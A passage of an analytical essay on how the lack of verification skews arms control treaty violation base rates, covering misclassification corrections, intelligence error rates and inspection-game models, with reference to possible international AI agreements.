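# How the absence of verification changes treaty compliance base rates

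## Treaties, verification and what counts as a violation rate

An arms control treaty is a written agreement between states to limit or ban certain weapons or military activities. Some of these treaties allow foreign inspectors into factories and missile bases, others rely on the parties watching one another by satellite, and a few provide for little beyond consultation. Past compliance is the natural starting point for estimating how often states break such treaties, and how often they might break one on artificial intelligence, but the record looks odd. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC), which bans germ weapons, has no inspectors, yet it has few proven violators, the clearest being the Soviet Union. The inspected treaties have several well-documented violators, including Iraq and North Korea on nuclear material and Syria on chemical weapons.

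This gap may exist because inspectors find violations, while a treaty without them can look clean because nobody was in a position to look. Taken at face value, it would mean that inspectors do nothing to stop cheating and perhaps encourage it. How much of the gap comes from detection and how much from cheating matters for AI, because an AI agreement could be made with or without inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on whether other countries can check compliance or must take it on trust. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that arms control checks rest on physical measurements, such as the neutron signature of a missile, which trained experts can validate independently. AI systems offer no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they appear. This difference is probably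 smaller for limits on hardware, since chips and electricity are physical and can be counted. If negotiators settle for weak checks, the BWC becomes the obvious comparison, but using its short list of violators as a base rate would be dangerous because the list may omit violations that nobody detected.

### The basic terms

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a set of past cases, called the reference class. If three of sixty past agreements collapsed within a decade, the base rate of collapse in that reference class is 5 per cent. A forecaster starts from the base rate and then adjusts for the case at hand. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which past cases to include.

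Verification is the process of both gathering evidence on a party's conduct and judging whether it complies, roughly as defined in *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre. Monitoring is the evidence-gathering part. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Edward Ifft, a retired State Department official, uses "verification" only for the judgement, which politicians make, though he grants that popular usage covers both steps. The wider sense suits a count of violations better, because a violation enters the public record only after somebody has collected evidence and somebody with authority has decided what it means. The US government puts the two steps into separate documents. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), when a president sends a treaty to the Senate, the Secretary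 of State signs a formal assessment of verification, and Congress will probably also receive a monitoring assessment from the intelligence agencies.

### Three classes of agreement

For base rates, the main difference between ways of checking compliance is whether inspectors have a right to enter sites. An inspected agreement gives them that right. Parties to a remotely monitored agreement check compliance from outside, mostly by national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. An uninspected agreement has no agreed means of checking compliance.

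| Class | Agreement | Dates | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected | Safeguards under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Treaty in force since 1970 | Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sampling, seals, cameras |
| Inspected | Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | In force since 1997 | Declarations, routine inspections, a right to demand "challenge" inspections |
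| Inspected | New START (US–Russian long-range nuclear weapons) | Signature 2010, expiry 2026 | On-site inspections, data exchanges, national technical means |
| Inspected to 2001, then remotely monitored | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Signature 1987, end 2019 | On-site inspections for 13 years; national technical means throughout |
| Remotely monitored | SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Both 1972; ABM to 2002 | National technical means |
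| Remotely monitored | SALT II | Signature 1979, never ratified | National technical means |
| Uninspected | BWC | Signature 1972, in force since 1975 | None agreed; consultation, complaint to the UN Security Council |
| Uninspected | Cyber commitments (a US–Chinese pledge against commercial hacking; UN norms) | 2015 | None |

Several of these placements need qualification. The BWC is not classed as remotely monitored, though one could argue for it because its parties use national technical means, as UNIDIR and VERTIC note. The SALT and ABM texts name those means as the way to check the treaty and forbid each side to interfere with them, whereas BWC parties use whatever intelligence they have. The CWC counts as inspected because of its routine visits, since no state has ever used its right to a challenge inspection, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The NPT row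 covers only safeguards, the checks on nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons, because IAEA inspectors have no authority over the treaty's other promises.

The INF Treaty is hard to classify because its inspection rights expired in May 2001, as the two sides had planned from the start. The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty during President Obama's second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). That was more than a decade after inspections ended. A dataset that classifies the whole treaty as "inspected" therefore records the alleged violation as one under inspection, although neither side had inspection rights at the time.

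### Who may declare a violation

UNIDIR and VERTIC distinguish between suspicions, allegations and findings of non-compliance. A dataset's violation rate depends on which of these it counts, and the institutions that can issue findings vary by class of agreement.

In treaties between two states, each government judges the other's compliance. The commission that served SALT and the ABM Treaty met in confidence and had no mandate to rule on compliance. Ifft writes that inspectors under the US–Russian treaties may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly to make inspections less confrontational and partly because a judgement may need evidence from beyond the site. Large treaties with their own organisations have a body that can rule on compliance, such as the Executive Council for the CWC and the Board of Governors for IAEA safeguards. In 2003 the Board of Governors reported North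 Korea's non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly, but neither had acted on it when Ifft wrote in 2005.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no body to verify compliance. A party can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a resolution. So a forecaster who counts only findings by a treaty's own institutions will get a violation rate of zero for the BWC, however many states have cheated. The Soviet violation is on record because Moscow eventually admitted it.

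Counting accusations avoids this problem but introduces others. The closest thing to a running list is the report that US law requires the president to send to Congress every year. The 2023 edition, the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, mainly covers conduct during 2022, which makes it easier to count accusations by year. The factual evidence comes from the intelligence agencies, according to the next edition (U.S. State Department, 2024). But the report is one government's opinion of its rivals, and the same government also assesses its own compliance. In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists complained that one edition offered little evidence for its charges. Coverage also changes between editions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation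 compared the 2018 and 2019 editions and found that the BWC chapter had gone from discussing only Russia to profiling several countries. A chart of American accusations under the BWC would therefore show a jump in 2019 even if no state had changed its behaviour.

Observers have alleged treaty violations that may not have happened and believed false explanations for real ones. Ifft recalls that some Cold War enforcers mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions, and that the seismic data may not have justified charges about the size of Soviet underground tests. Yet when anthrax escaped from an illegal Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some people in the West believed them. Findings are safer evidence of a violation than accusations are, but the absence of a finding is poor evidence of compliance, and hardly evidence at all for agreements without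 inspections.

### Broken purposes and missed deadlines

States often breach treaties in small ways. They file declarations late or leave them incomplete, fail to pay their dues, or never pass the domestic laws they promised. Ifft separates these technical or unintentional lapses from violations of real military significance, with a middle group that matters mainly because the press or Congress takes an interest. He thinks technical lapses are so common that many countries, including the United States, would count as violators under a zero-tolerance rule. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties similarly reserves the term "material breach" for repudiating a treaty in a way the Convention does not permit or violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

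A rate that includes these lapses will therefore be very high, and highest for inspected treaties, because inspection creates duties of its own. Each party to the INF Treaty had to update its missile data every six months and get visiting inspectors to a site within nine hours of their naming it. The inspection protocol of START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, runs to 74 pages (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). SALT I had no such protocol. A count that doesn't separate these lapses from cheating on weapons will make inspected treaties look worse even if their parties cheat no more than others.

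Wording has a similar effect. Drawing on compliance research, Simmons (2010) notes in *Treaty Compliance and Violation* that precise treaty language narrows the range of reasonable interpretations and so makes a breach harder to deny. Vague promises produce fewer undeniable violations. They also tempt people to treat a capability as a violation. Ifft observes that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons, but that this ability doesn't put it in breach. A data centre big enough for a forbidden training run would raise the same confusion.

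Some procedural breaches still matter, however. Iraq's incomplete declarations to UN inspectors in the 1990s were formally procedural failures, but they hid a biological weapons programme. Refusing a compulsory inspection may itself be a violation, and other states tend to read it as an admission of guilt. The sensible rule is probably to count central breaches in the main rate, list false declarations and refusals of access separately as warning signs, and leave out late reports. This is close to the standard the United States has used in the past to judge whether a treaty is verifiable. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes that standard as confidence in detecting militarily significant violations early enough to respond, which means some small violations may go undetected.

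### Per agreement, per party or per party-year

Even when everyone agrees on the list of violations, the rate depends on whether they are counted per agreement, per party or per party-year (one state bound by one agreement for one year). The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the ABM Treaty and later admitted it. Counted per agreement, the ABM Treaty is one broken treaty. Counted per party, one of its two members violated it, a rate of 50 per cent. The treaty bound two sides for about thirty years, or about sixty party-years, so the radar gives a rate of one new violation per sixty party-years, or 1.7 per cent. In a treaty with 190 members, a single violator would give a per-party rate of about half of one per cent.

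The choice of unit can even reverse a ranking. Take two invented treaties:

| | Treaty A | Treaty B |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 100 | 50 |
| Years in force | 40 | 4 |
| Party-years | 4,000 | 200 |
| Parties that ever violated | 5 | 2 |
| Length of each violation | 4 years | 2 years |
| Violated at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Share of parties in violation at some time | 5% | 4% |
| Share of party-years in violation | 20 / 4,000 = 0.5% | 4 / 200 = 2% |

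The two treaties have the same violation rate per agreement. Treaty A's rate is higher per party, but Treaty B's is four times as high per party-year, because almost as large a share of its members committed violations in a tenth of the time. The last two rows describe the same conduct. Since the BWC is more than fifty years old and any AI agreement would start at zero, per-party figures would make the new agreement look better by comparison for decades.

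Party-years have their own ambiguity. A secret programme that runs for twenty years is one violation if one counts beginnings and twenty violating party-years if one counts duration. Duration tells a forecaster how likely it is that a given state is cheating at a given moment. Beginnings are what one needs to estimate whether anybody will start. If *h* is the chance that a party begins a violation in any one year, the chance of at least one violation among *n* parties over *T* years is

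1 − (1 − *h*)^(*nT*).

Five violations of Treaty A began in 4,000 party-years, so *h* is 0.125 per cent per party-year. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation within ten years is about 2.5 per cent for a two-party agreement and about 71 per cent for a hundred-party agreement. States can therefore comply with a treaty almost all the time even when at least one of them will probably violate it.

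A state also stops contributing party-years when it leaves a treaty. Withdrawal or suspension can end an agreement without adding to its violation rate, so exits need a separate count. A violation rate among members does not measure what the treaty achieved. Simmons explains that some studies compare states that ratified with states that did not, while others look only at differences among the parties and so cannot show how members behave relative to outsiders.

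The formula assumes that parties cheat independently of one another and that every party-year carries the same risk. Real treaties violate both assumptions, especially the second. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that the IAEA spends enormous resources checking every NPT member without nuclear weapons, although only a tiny minority might be likely to violate the treaty. Including all the others in the denominator lowers the average rate. This problem would be worse for an agreement on large AI training runs, because few states have the chips to break it. Adding a hundred signatories without those chips would lower the measured rate without reducing the danger.

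## How undetected violations distort the count

The observed violation rate (*q*) is the share of parties recorded as violators, which includes both violators who were caught and compliant parties who were falsely accused. If we know what share of violators are caught and what share of compliant parties are falsely accused, we can calculate the true violation rate (*v*) from *q*. Epidemiologists solved the same problem long ago to estimate how many people have a disease from a test that misses some cases and wrongly flags some healthy people.

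### The counting formula

Two more quantities are needed. The detection probability (*d*) is the chance that a real violation comes to light within a stated period, such as a year. The false-accusation rate (*f*) is the chance that others judge a complying party to be in violation during that period. Out of all parties, a share *v* × *d* cheat and get caught, while a share (1 − *v*) × *f* comply and face an accusation anyway. Adding them gives the observed rate:

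*q* = *v*·*d* + (1 − *v*)·*f*

The right-hand side is the same as *f* + *v*(*d* − *f*). Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by (*d* − *f*) gives the true rate:

*v* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it the same way, with "sensitivity" for *d* and "specificity" for 1 − *f*.

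Here is how it works for two invented regimes, one with inspectors and one without. The last column changes only the false-accusation rate.

| | Inspected | Uninspected | Uninspected, higher *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate, *q* | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Detection probability, *d* | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| False-accusation rate, *f* | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| True rate, *v* | about 10% | 20% | 0% |

The uninspected regime has a lower recorded violation rate than the inspected one, but twice as many violators. Of its 1,000 parties, 200 cheat and 40 of those are caught. Another 40 accusations fall on the 800 parties that comply, for a total of 80, or 8 per cent of all parties. This could produce a gap like the one between the Biological Weapons Convention and the inspected treaties even if inspections reduced cheating. But the last column also has 80 accusations with no violators at all, because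 8 per cent of its 1,000 compliant parties are falsely accused.

### Why the observed rate cannot settle the true one

The formula is one equation with three unknowns, so the same *q* is consistent with many values of *v*. The next table shows the true rate for different values of *d* and *f* when the observed rate is 8 per cent.

| | *f* = 0.02 | *f* = 0.05 | *f* = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.1 | 75% | 60% | 0% |
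| *d* = 0.2 | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| *d* = 0.4 | 16% | 9% | 0% |
| *d* = 0.8 | 8% | 4% | 0% |

Most of the uncertainty is in the top rows, where detection is poor. When *d* is only slightly larger than *f*, the correction divides by a small number and magnifies any error. Raising *f* by one percentage point lowers the estimate of *v* by nearly six points in the uninspected example, but by little more than one in the inspected example. If *d* equals *f*, the guilty and the innocent are accused at the same rate, and the record contains no information about *v*. The estimate can also be negative when *q* is below *f*, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls meaningless as a rate of disease. A negative result usually means that the assumed *f* is too high or the sample is too small.

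A small false-positive rate can greatly affect an estimate of how common something is, as a dispute over COVID-19 shows. Early in the pandemic, researchers tested residents of Santa Clara County in California for antibodies, and about 1.5 per cent of the tests came back positive. They estimated the false-positive rate from 401 samples known to be negative, two of which the test had wrongly flagged. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) accounted for the uncertainty in that rate and put the true infection rate between 0.09 and 3.51 per cent. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) found that the data alone could not rule out a rate of zero. The test's detection probability was about 80 per cent, far higher than anyone should assume for a treaty without inspectors.

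Those researchers could try the test on samples whose status they knew. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did the same with a language model that judged whether pairs of comments from peer reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 94, so *d* was 0.871 and *f* was 0.032. The paper then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, assuming that both rates stayed constant. Arms control has no equivalent set of states whose compliance is known for certain and on which an intelligence agency could test its judgments.

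The values of *d* and *f* also depend on what a researcher counts as an accusation. The 2020 US compliance report listed Chinese activities that "raise concern" and stated that Washington could not rule out low-yield nuclear tests, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that it did not explicitly accuse China of conducting them. Counting such remarks as accusations catches more real violations but also more innocent parties, so both *d* and *f* go up. Two datasets with different thresholds therefore need different corrections, even if they come from the same report.

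### What silence proves

Forecasters usually meet the problem from the other side. They have a party that nobody has accused, and they want to know how reassuring that is. Suppose that before looking at the record they put the chance of a violation at 20 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that remains after a period without an accusation is

*v*(1 − *d*) / [*v*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *v*)(1 − *f*)],

where *v* is now the prior probability. This is one minus what *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines as the negative predictive value, the chance that a patient with a negative test is healthy.

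In the uninspected regime, where *d* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.05, 200 of 1,000 parties are violators, and 160 of them go unaccused. So do 760 of the 800 parties that comply. Violators therefore make up 160 of the 920 unaccused parties, or about 17 per cent. A clean record lowers the estimated chance that a party is a violator by less than three points, from 20 per cent. In the inspected regime, only 40 violators and 784 compliant parties go unaccused, so the chance that an unaccused party is a violator falls to about 5 per cent.

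Accusations are also stronger evidence under inspection. From the same prior of 20 per cent, an accusation raises the chance of a violation to about 91 per cent in the inspected regime and to 50 per cent in the uninspected one. So without inspectors, forecasters should not revise their estimates very much after either a clean record or an accusation.

A longer period without a detected violation should be stronger evidence of compliance, but how much stronger depends on why violations stay hidden. Suppose there are no false accusations, the prior probability of a violation is 20 per cent, and any violation lasts ten years. If every violation has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered each year, only 11 per cent would go unnoticed for the whole decade, and ten years without a detection would lower the probability of a violation to under 3 per cent. If instead half of violators can never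 be detected and the other half face a 40 per cent chance each year, the average chance of discovery in the first year is still 20 per cent, but ten years without a detection would lower the probability of a violation only to about 11 per cent. The second case is probably closer to how secret programmes work, since a method of concealment that fooled outsiders last year will often fool them again. For example, Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, describes how a state that knows when a satellite passes overhead can stop its forbidden work for that time. More passes on the same timetable would therefore reveal almost nothing new.

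### Violations that have not surfaced yet

Even violations that are eventually discovered may take years to come to light, so recent ones are missing from the data. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends before all the patients have died or relapsed. They cannot count the survivors as cured, because those patients may still die or relapse later, and survival analysis exists largely to handle such cut-off data. Treaty researchers have a harder problem because they have no list of undiscovered violations, whereas medical researchers know which patients' outcomes are still unknown.

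Delayed discovery can make violations appear to decline even when states cheat at a constant rate. Suppose one violation begins at the start of each year for ten years, each continues, and outsiders have a 20 per cent chance per year of discovering it. By the end of the decade, they will on average have found 4.1 of the five violations from the first half and 2.3 of the five from the second. A chart of discovered violations by starting date would show a fall of more than 40 per cent. With an annual chance of 80 per cent, outsiders would on average have found practically all of the first five and 4.8 of the second five, and the chart would be nearly flat.

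Some violations have taken years to confirm. Chayes recounts that the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak remained a mystery until relations with Moscow improved. She also describes how Iraq eluded nuclear inspectors before 1991, which shows that a right of access does not guarantee quick discovery. A dataset compiled in 1985 would have listed neither case as a confirmed violation.

One remedy is to leave the latest years out of the base rate, and another is to scale up their counts. At a 20 per cent annual chance of discovery, only about half of the violations that began three years ago will have surfaced by now, so the known count for that year should be roughly doubled. But discovery delays can only be measured for violations that were eventually discovered, and these tend to be the easier ones to find, so scaling up will tend to correct too little. For a new agreement, the problem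 affects the whole record because every violation would be recent.

### Ways to estimate the chance of discovery

Researchers cannot observe *d* directly, so they have to infer it. A simple method compares two independent sources, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose satellites detect 12 violations and informants report 10, with 6 on both lists. The satellites found 6 of the informants' 10, which suggests that they find about 60 per cent of all violations. The total would then be about 20 (12 ÷ 0.6). The two lists together contain 16 different violations, so about four remain undetected.

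The main weakness of this method is its assumption that the two sources are independent. Intelligence agencies share tips, and a satellite may have been watching a site because of an informant's report. If such tips raised the overlap from 6 to 9, the same calculation would give a detection rate of 90 per cent and almost no hidden violations. Some programmes may also be undetectable by either source. Both problems make the estimate of *d* too high. Serious violations of arms control treaties are also few, so moving one case from one list to both can change the result noticeably.

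Defectors and opened archives offer a better check because they reveal what outsiders could only guess at the time. Latham's *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting* compares CIA reports on the Soviet nuclear arsenal with credible post-Cold War estimates to test whether analysts bent their reports towards the president's existing beliefs. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* compares several countries' intelligence assessments of Israel's nuclear programme with what is now known about it. The CIA missed the reactor complex at Dimona, and the other agencies did worse. Israel broke no treaty by building it, but the case is evidence of how well outsiders can detect a large secret project.

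Hindsight of this kind is available only for some countries. Archives open after a regime falls or changes course, and defectors need a place to go and information to share. Governments that have stayed in power and kept their secrets are missing from the sample, though they may have the most to hide. This method therefore probably overestimates *d* for the states that worry forecasters most.

Economists have a third method, detection-controlled estimation, which doesn't depend on violations coming to light later. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein 1989) applied it to more than 1,000 inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The method models violation and detection separately. One equation estimates the chance that a plant breaks a rule, based on features of the plant. A second estimates the chance that an inspector notices the violation, based on features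 of the inspection. The data show only the product of these two probabilities, because a report without a violation may mean that the plant complied or that the inspector missed a violation.

Researchers can separate the detection rate from the violation rate if something affects detection but not violation, such as which inspector visits. If one inspector records violations at 30 per cent of plants and another at 15 per cent of very similar plants, the plants can hardly explain the difference, so the second inspector must be missing at least half of the violations. This comparison gives only relative detection rates. To get absolute rates, a researcher needs a further assumption, for example that the best inspector finds every violation. The simplest version of the method also assumes that inspectors never record a violation that did not occur, which means setting *f* to zero.

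Feinstein modelled the number of violations in each inspection period, allowing for violations that persisted from one inspection to the next. He used the results to rank plants by how likely they were to break rules and to measure how detection rates varied among inspectors. He also examined whether undetected violations were related to "abnormal occurrences", the regulator's term for serious safety events. This is a useful check on the method, because real undetected violations should sometimes have visible consequences.

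Treaties rarely produce data like these. Nuclear regulators repeatedly inspect similar plants under one set of rules, whereas serious arms control violations are too rare to allow comparisons between inspectors. Applied to an existing treaty, the method would mostly measure how well inspectors detect minor violations such as late paperwork. It might work better for an AI agreement that sent rotating teams to hundreds of data centres, provided the teams did not choose sites based on suspicion. If the best inspectors always went to the most suspicious sites, which inspector visited a site would no longer be independent of whether a violation had occurred there.

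### Errors in both directions

The best numbers on both kinds of error come from American forecasts about nuclear weapons. Miller's online appendix for *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) scores 199 assessments from US National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' joint reports, of whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. The assessments date from 1957 to 1966, and each counts as correct if analysts put the odds on the side that later proved right. One can work out *d* and *f* from the counts in the appendix:

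| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 43 | 156 |
| Analysts predicted proliferation | 32 (74%) | 51 (33%) |
| Proliferation was the right answer | 18 (42%) | 56 (36%) |
| *d* | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| *f* | 0.72 | 0.08 |

In the late 1950s the analysts raised the alarm about nearly three-quarters of the countries that had no such intention, including Canada and Sweden. Their alarms were almost uninformative because *d* and *f* were nearly equal. By the 1960s they had eliminated most false alarms and still caught the same share of real cases. Anyone who counted only the alarms would have concluded that the danger had fallen by more than half, when it had hardly changed.

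The correction would not have helped without the right inputs. Putting the 1960s values of *d* and *f* into the formula for 1957–58 gives a true rate of 97 per cent instead of 42. As *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns, the correction needs unbiased accuracy figures for the application at hand. These forecasts are limited evidence about treaties because they concern intentions, predate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and include the same countries many times (West Germany and Japan 20 times each). A false-accusation rate of 0.08 is therefore a rough guide at best, but the same figure reduced the true rate to zero in the invented example.

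*Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of a study by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, examined US intelligence estimates of nuclear programmes in 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated the programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. The main causes were political, but cultural and organisational biases also contributed. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that Montgomery, in 2010, counted overestimates in nine of the 16 cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

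The study mostly measures exaggeration of the size or speed of a programme, so nine out of 16 is not a false-accusation rate of 56 per cent. Every country in the sample is there because people thought it had sought nuclear weapons, so the study cannot show how often analysts accuse countries that never did. Such exaggeration matters for treaties that set a numerical limit, because it can make a party below the limit look like a violator. It matters less for a total ban, which even a small programme breaks.

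Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, used archives on Cold War intelligence and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He calculated that British and American estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90 per cent of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Bollfrass scored individual estimates, while Montgomery and Mount's numbers are for whole national programmes, so in their count one bad episode can decide a country's result even if dozens of routine estimates about it were accurate. Bollfrass's unit is closer to what a forecaster needs for a yearly base rate, but the two studies disagree too much to assume that the errors cancel out. He also found that intelligence assessments tended to be better where the International Atomic Energy Agency applied stricter inspections, so the accuracy of outside intelligence may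 depend on inspectors.

US intelligence made both errors in Iraq. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Failures of Intelligence* (2014), points out that it failed to detect Saddam Hussein's nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War and then, before the 2003 invasion, assessed that a halted programme was still active. A 2002 National Intelligence Estimate formally concluded that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Gareth Porter, an investigative journalist, blames this conclusion on a policy climate that took those programmes for granted. American officials also showed the UN Security Council satellite images of trucks as evidence of mobile weapons laboratories, a claim Chayes calls an embarrassment. No active weapons programmes turned up after the invasion.

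Iraq had deceived inspectors before, which helps to explain the mistake, because analysts could read a lack of evidence as better concealment. A reputation for cheating can therefore raise *f* for the states that a forecaster already suspects, and a single *f* for all parties will be too low for them. Better access seems to have reduced the error. Chayes notes that the UN inspectors who returned before the invasion were more accurate than US intelligence. They also had stronger powers than the nuclear inspectors whom Iraq had evaded before 1991. She adds that having inspectors in Iraq until 1998 arguably contributed to Saddam's decision to give up his weapons. If so, inspections had lowered *v* in Iraq while the accusations against it were growing.

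## How the chance of being caught changes the decision to cheat

A government that expects inspectors to find a violation may decide not to commit it, so the true violation rate (*v*) depends on the detection probability (*d*). The correction in the previous section leaves out this effect because it treats *v* as fixed and assumes that better monitoring only reveals more of the violations. Applying a base rate from inspected agreements to an uninspected one therefore requires estimating both how much more cheating there will be and how much less likely it is to be detected.

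### The deterrence condition

Suppose a government gains *G* from a violation that stays secret and loses *L* from one that others discover, compared with complying. A violation then brings *G* with probability 1 − *d* and costs *L* with probability *d*, so on average it is worth (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*. This is negative, and the government does better to comply, when

*d* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for states under arms control treaties. If *G* is 4, the threshold is 0.4 when *L* is 6 and 0.8 when *L* is 1. Monitoring that finds 60 per cent of violations would therefore deter the government when *L* is 6, but not when punishment is so weak that *L* is 1.

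A single government changes its decision only when *d* crosses its threshold, so raising *d* from 0.1 to 0.3 changes nothing if the threshold is 0.4. Across many governments the effect is more gradual, because some have more to gain than others. For example, a treaty might have 100 parties, of which 90 have no reason to cheat and the other ten would gain 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Each would lose 6 if others found out. When *d* is 0.2, cheating is worthwhile for any party that would gain more than 1.5, so nine parties cheat and outsiders catch 1.8 of them on average. When *d* is 0.55, cheating is worthwhile only above a gain of 7.3, so three parties cheat and outsiders catch about 1.7. The increase in *d* prevents two-thirds of the violations, but the number caught barely changes.

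False accusations make deterrence harder, because a government can be accused even if it complies. If false accusations happen at rate *f* and the government loses *F* from each one, Avenhaus's version of the threshold becomes (*G* + *fF*) / (*G* + *L*). With *G* at 4, *L* at 6, *F* at 3 and *f* at 0.2, false accusations raise the threshold from 0.4 to 0.46.

### The inspection game

The deterrence condition takes *d* as given, but inspectors choose how often to inspect, and their choice depends on how much cheating they expect. Game theorists model the decisions to inspect and to cheat together as an inspection game. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines this as a game in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking.

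In the simplest version, the inspector and the government choose at the same time. An inspection always reveals any violation, but the inspector loses *c* by carrying it out. If a violation goes undetected, the inspector loses *D*, which is more than *c*.

| | Government complies | Government violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | Inspector −*c*, government 0 | Inspector −*c*, government −*L* |
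| Inspector does not inspect | Inspector 0, government 0 | Inspector −*D*, government *G* |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the government complies. Inspections then waste money, so the inspector stops. The government then starts to cheat, which makes inspections worthwhile again. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, is for both to act unpredictably.

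The inspector inspects just often enough to make cheating worthless on average, which is a share *G* / (*G* + *L*) of the time. The government cheats just often enough to leave the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. Inspecting costs *c*, and not inspecting costs *v* × *D* on average, so

*v* = *c* / *D*.

Both results follow from the general formulas of von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*. The surprise is that *L* does not affect the violation rate. Here is what happens when *c* is 1, *D* is 20, *G* is 4 and the penalty increases:

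| | *L* = 6 | *L* = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of periods with an inspection | 40% | 20% |
| Share of periods with a violation | 5% | 5% |
| Share with a detected violation | 2% | 1% |
| Share with an undetected violation | 3% | 4% |

The heavier penalty halves the number of inspections and leaves the number of violations unchanged. If the government cheated less than 5 per cent of the time, the inspector would stop inspecting. The penalty also halves the number of recorded violations, which a forecaster could easily mistake for better compliance.

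This result depends on who benefits from the punishment. Avenhaus also models ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. The share of passengers without a ticket is then the cost of a check divided by the fine, so heavier fines do reduce fare-dodging. Treaty inspectors keep no fines, and von Stengel notes that even a detected violation is normally worse for them than compliance, because it means the inspection regime has failed. If their loss from a detected violation is *E*, the violation rate rises to *c* / (*D* − *E*). Setting *E* to 10 in the example doubles the rate to 10 per cent.

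In Munich, according to Avenhaus, fares were checked about as often as the model recommends, so fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare-dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors. A government that learns of inspections beforehand has the same advantage, so a count of inspections can overstate *d*.

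### Announcing inspections in advance

Some cheating always remains in this game because the inspector is free to stop inspecting. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) considers an inspector who can announce a strategy in advance. The other party cannot openly threaten to cheat because it has already promised to comply.

In von Stengel's analysis, the inspector uses a roulette wheel or another randomising device with a verifiable probability, and sets the chance of inspection at *G* / (*G* + *L*) or very slightly above. The government knows this probability but not when the inspections will happen. Since it can no longer gain by cheating, it complies, and *v* falls from *c* / *D* to zero with practically the same number of inspections. Heavier penalties are now useful too, since raising *L* from 6 to 16 in the example lets the inspector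 make half as many visits and still prevent all violations.

The announcement works only if the inspector keeps inspecting a government that seems to be complying. This is more likely when the treaty itself fixes the inspections, whereas an intelligence agency can move its analysts and satellites to other targets at any time. The *c* / *D* result therefore probably applies better to remotely monitored agreements than to inspected ones.

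But fixing the number of inspections creates a different problem, because the government can count them. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector with a limited number of inspections to use within a set time. In the smallest case, there are two periods and one inspection, and the government gains 1 from a secret violation and loses 1 from a detected one. Using the inspection in the first period leaves the second unprotected, while saving it leaves the first unprotected. The inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with a probability of one-third and otherwise to wait.

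If the inspector announces this plan, the government complies in the first period and cheats in the second only if the inspection has already been used. It therefore cheats one time in three, and the inspector never catches it. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set a frequency of inspections and let a public randomising device decide when they happen. The INF Treaty fits the model, since the alleged Russian violation came after the scheduled end of inspections, but one case cannot show that the end of inspections led to the alleged violation.

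### How many sites to visit

When a treaty covers many sites, *d* depends on how many of them inspectors visit. Suppose a state declares 100 sites, five are in breach, and inspectors visit 20 chosen at random. They find nothing only if all five are among the 80 sites they skip. The chance of that is

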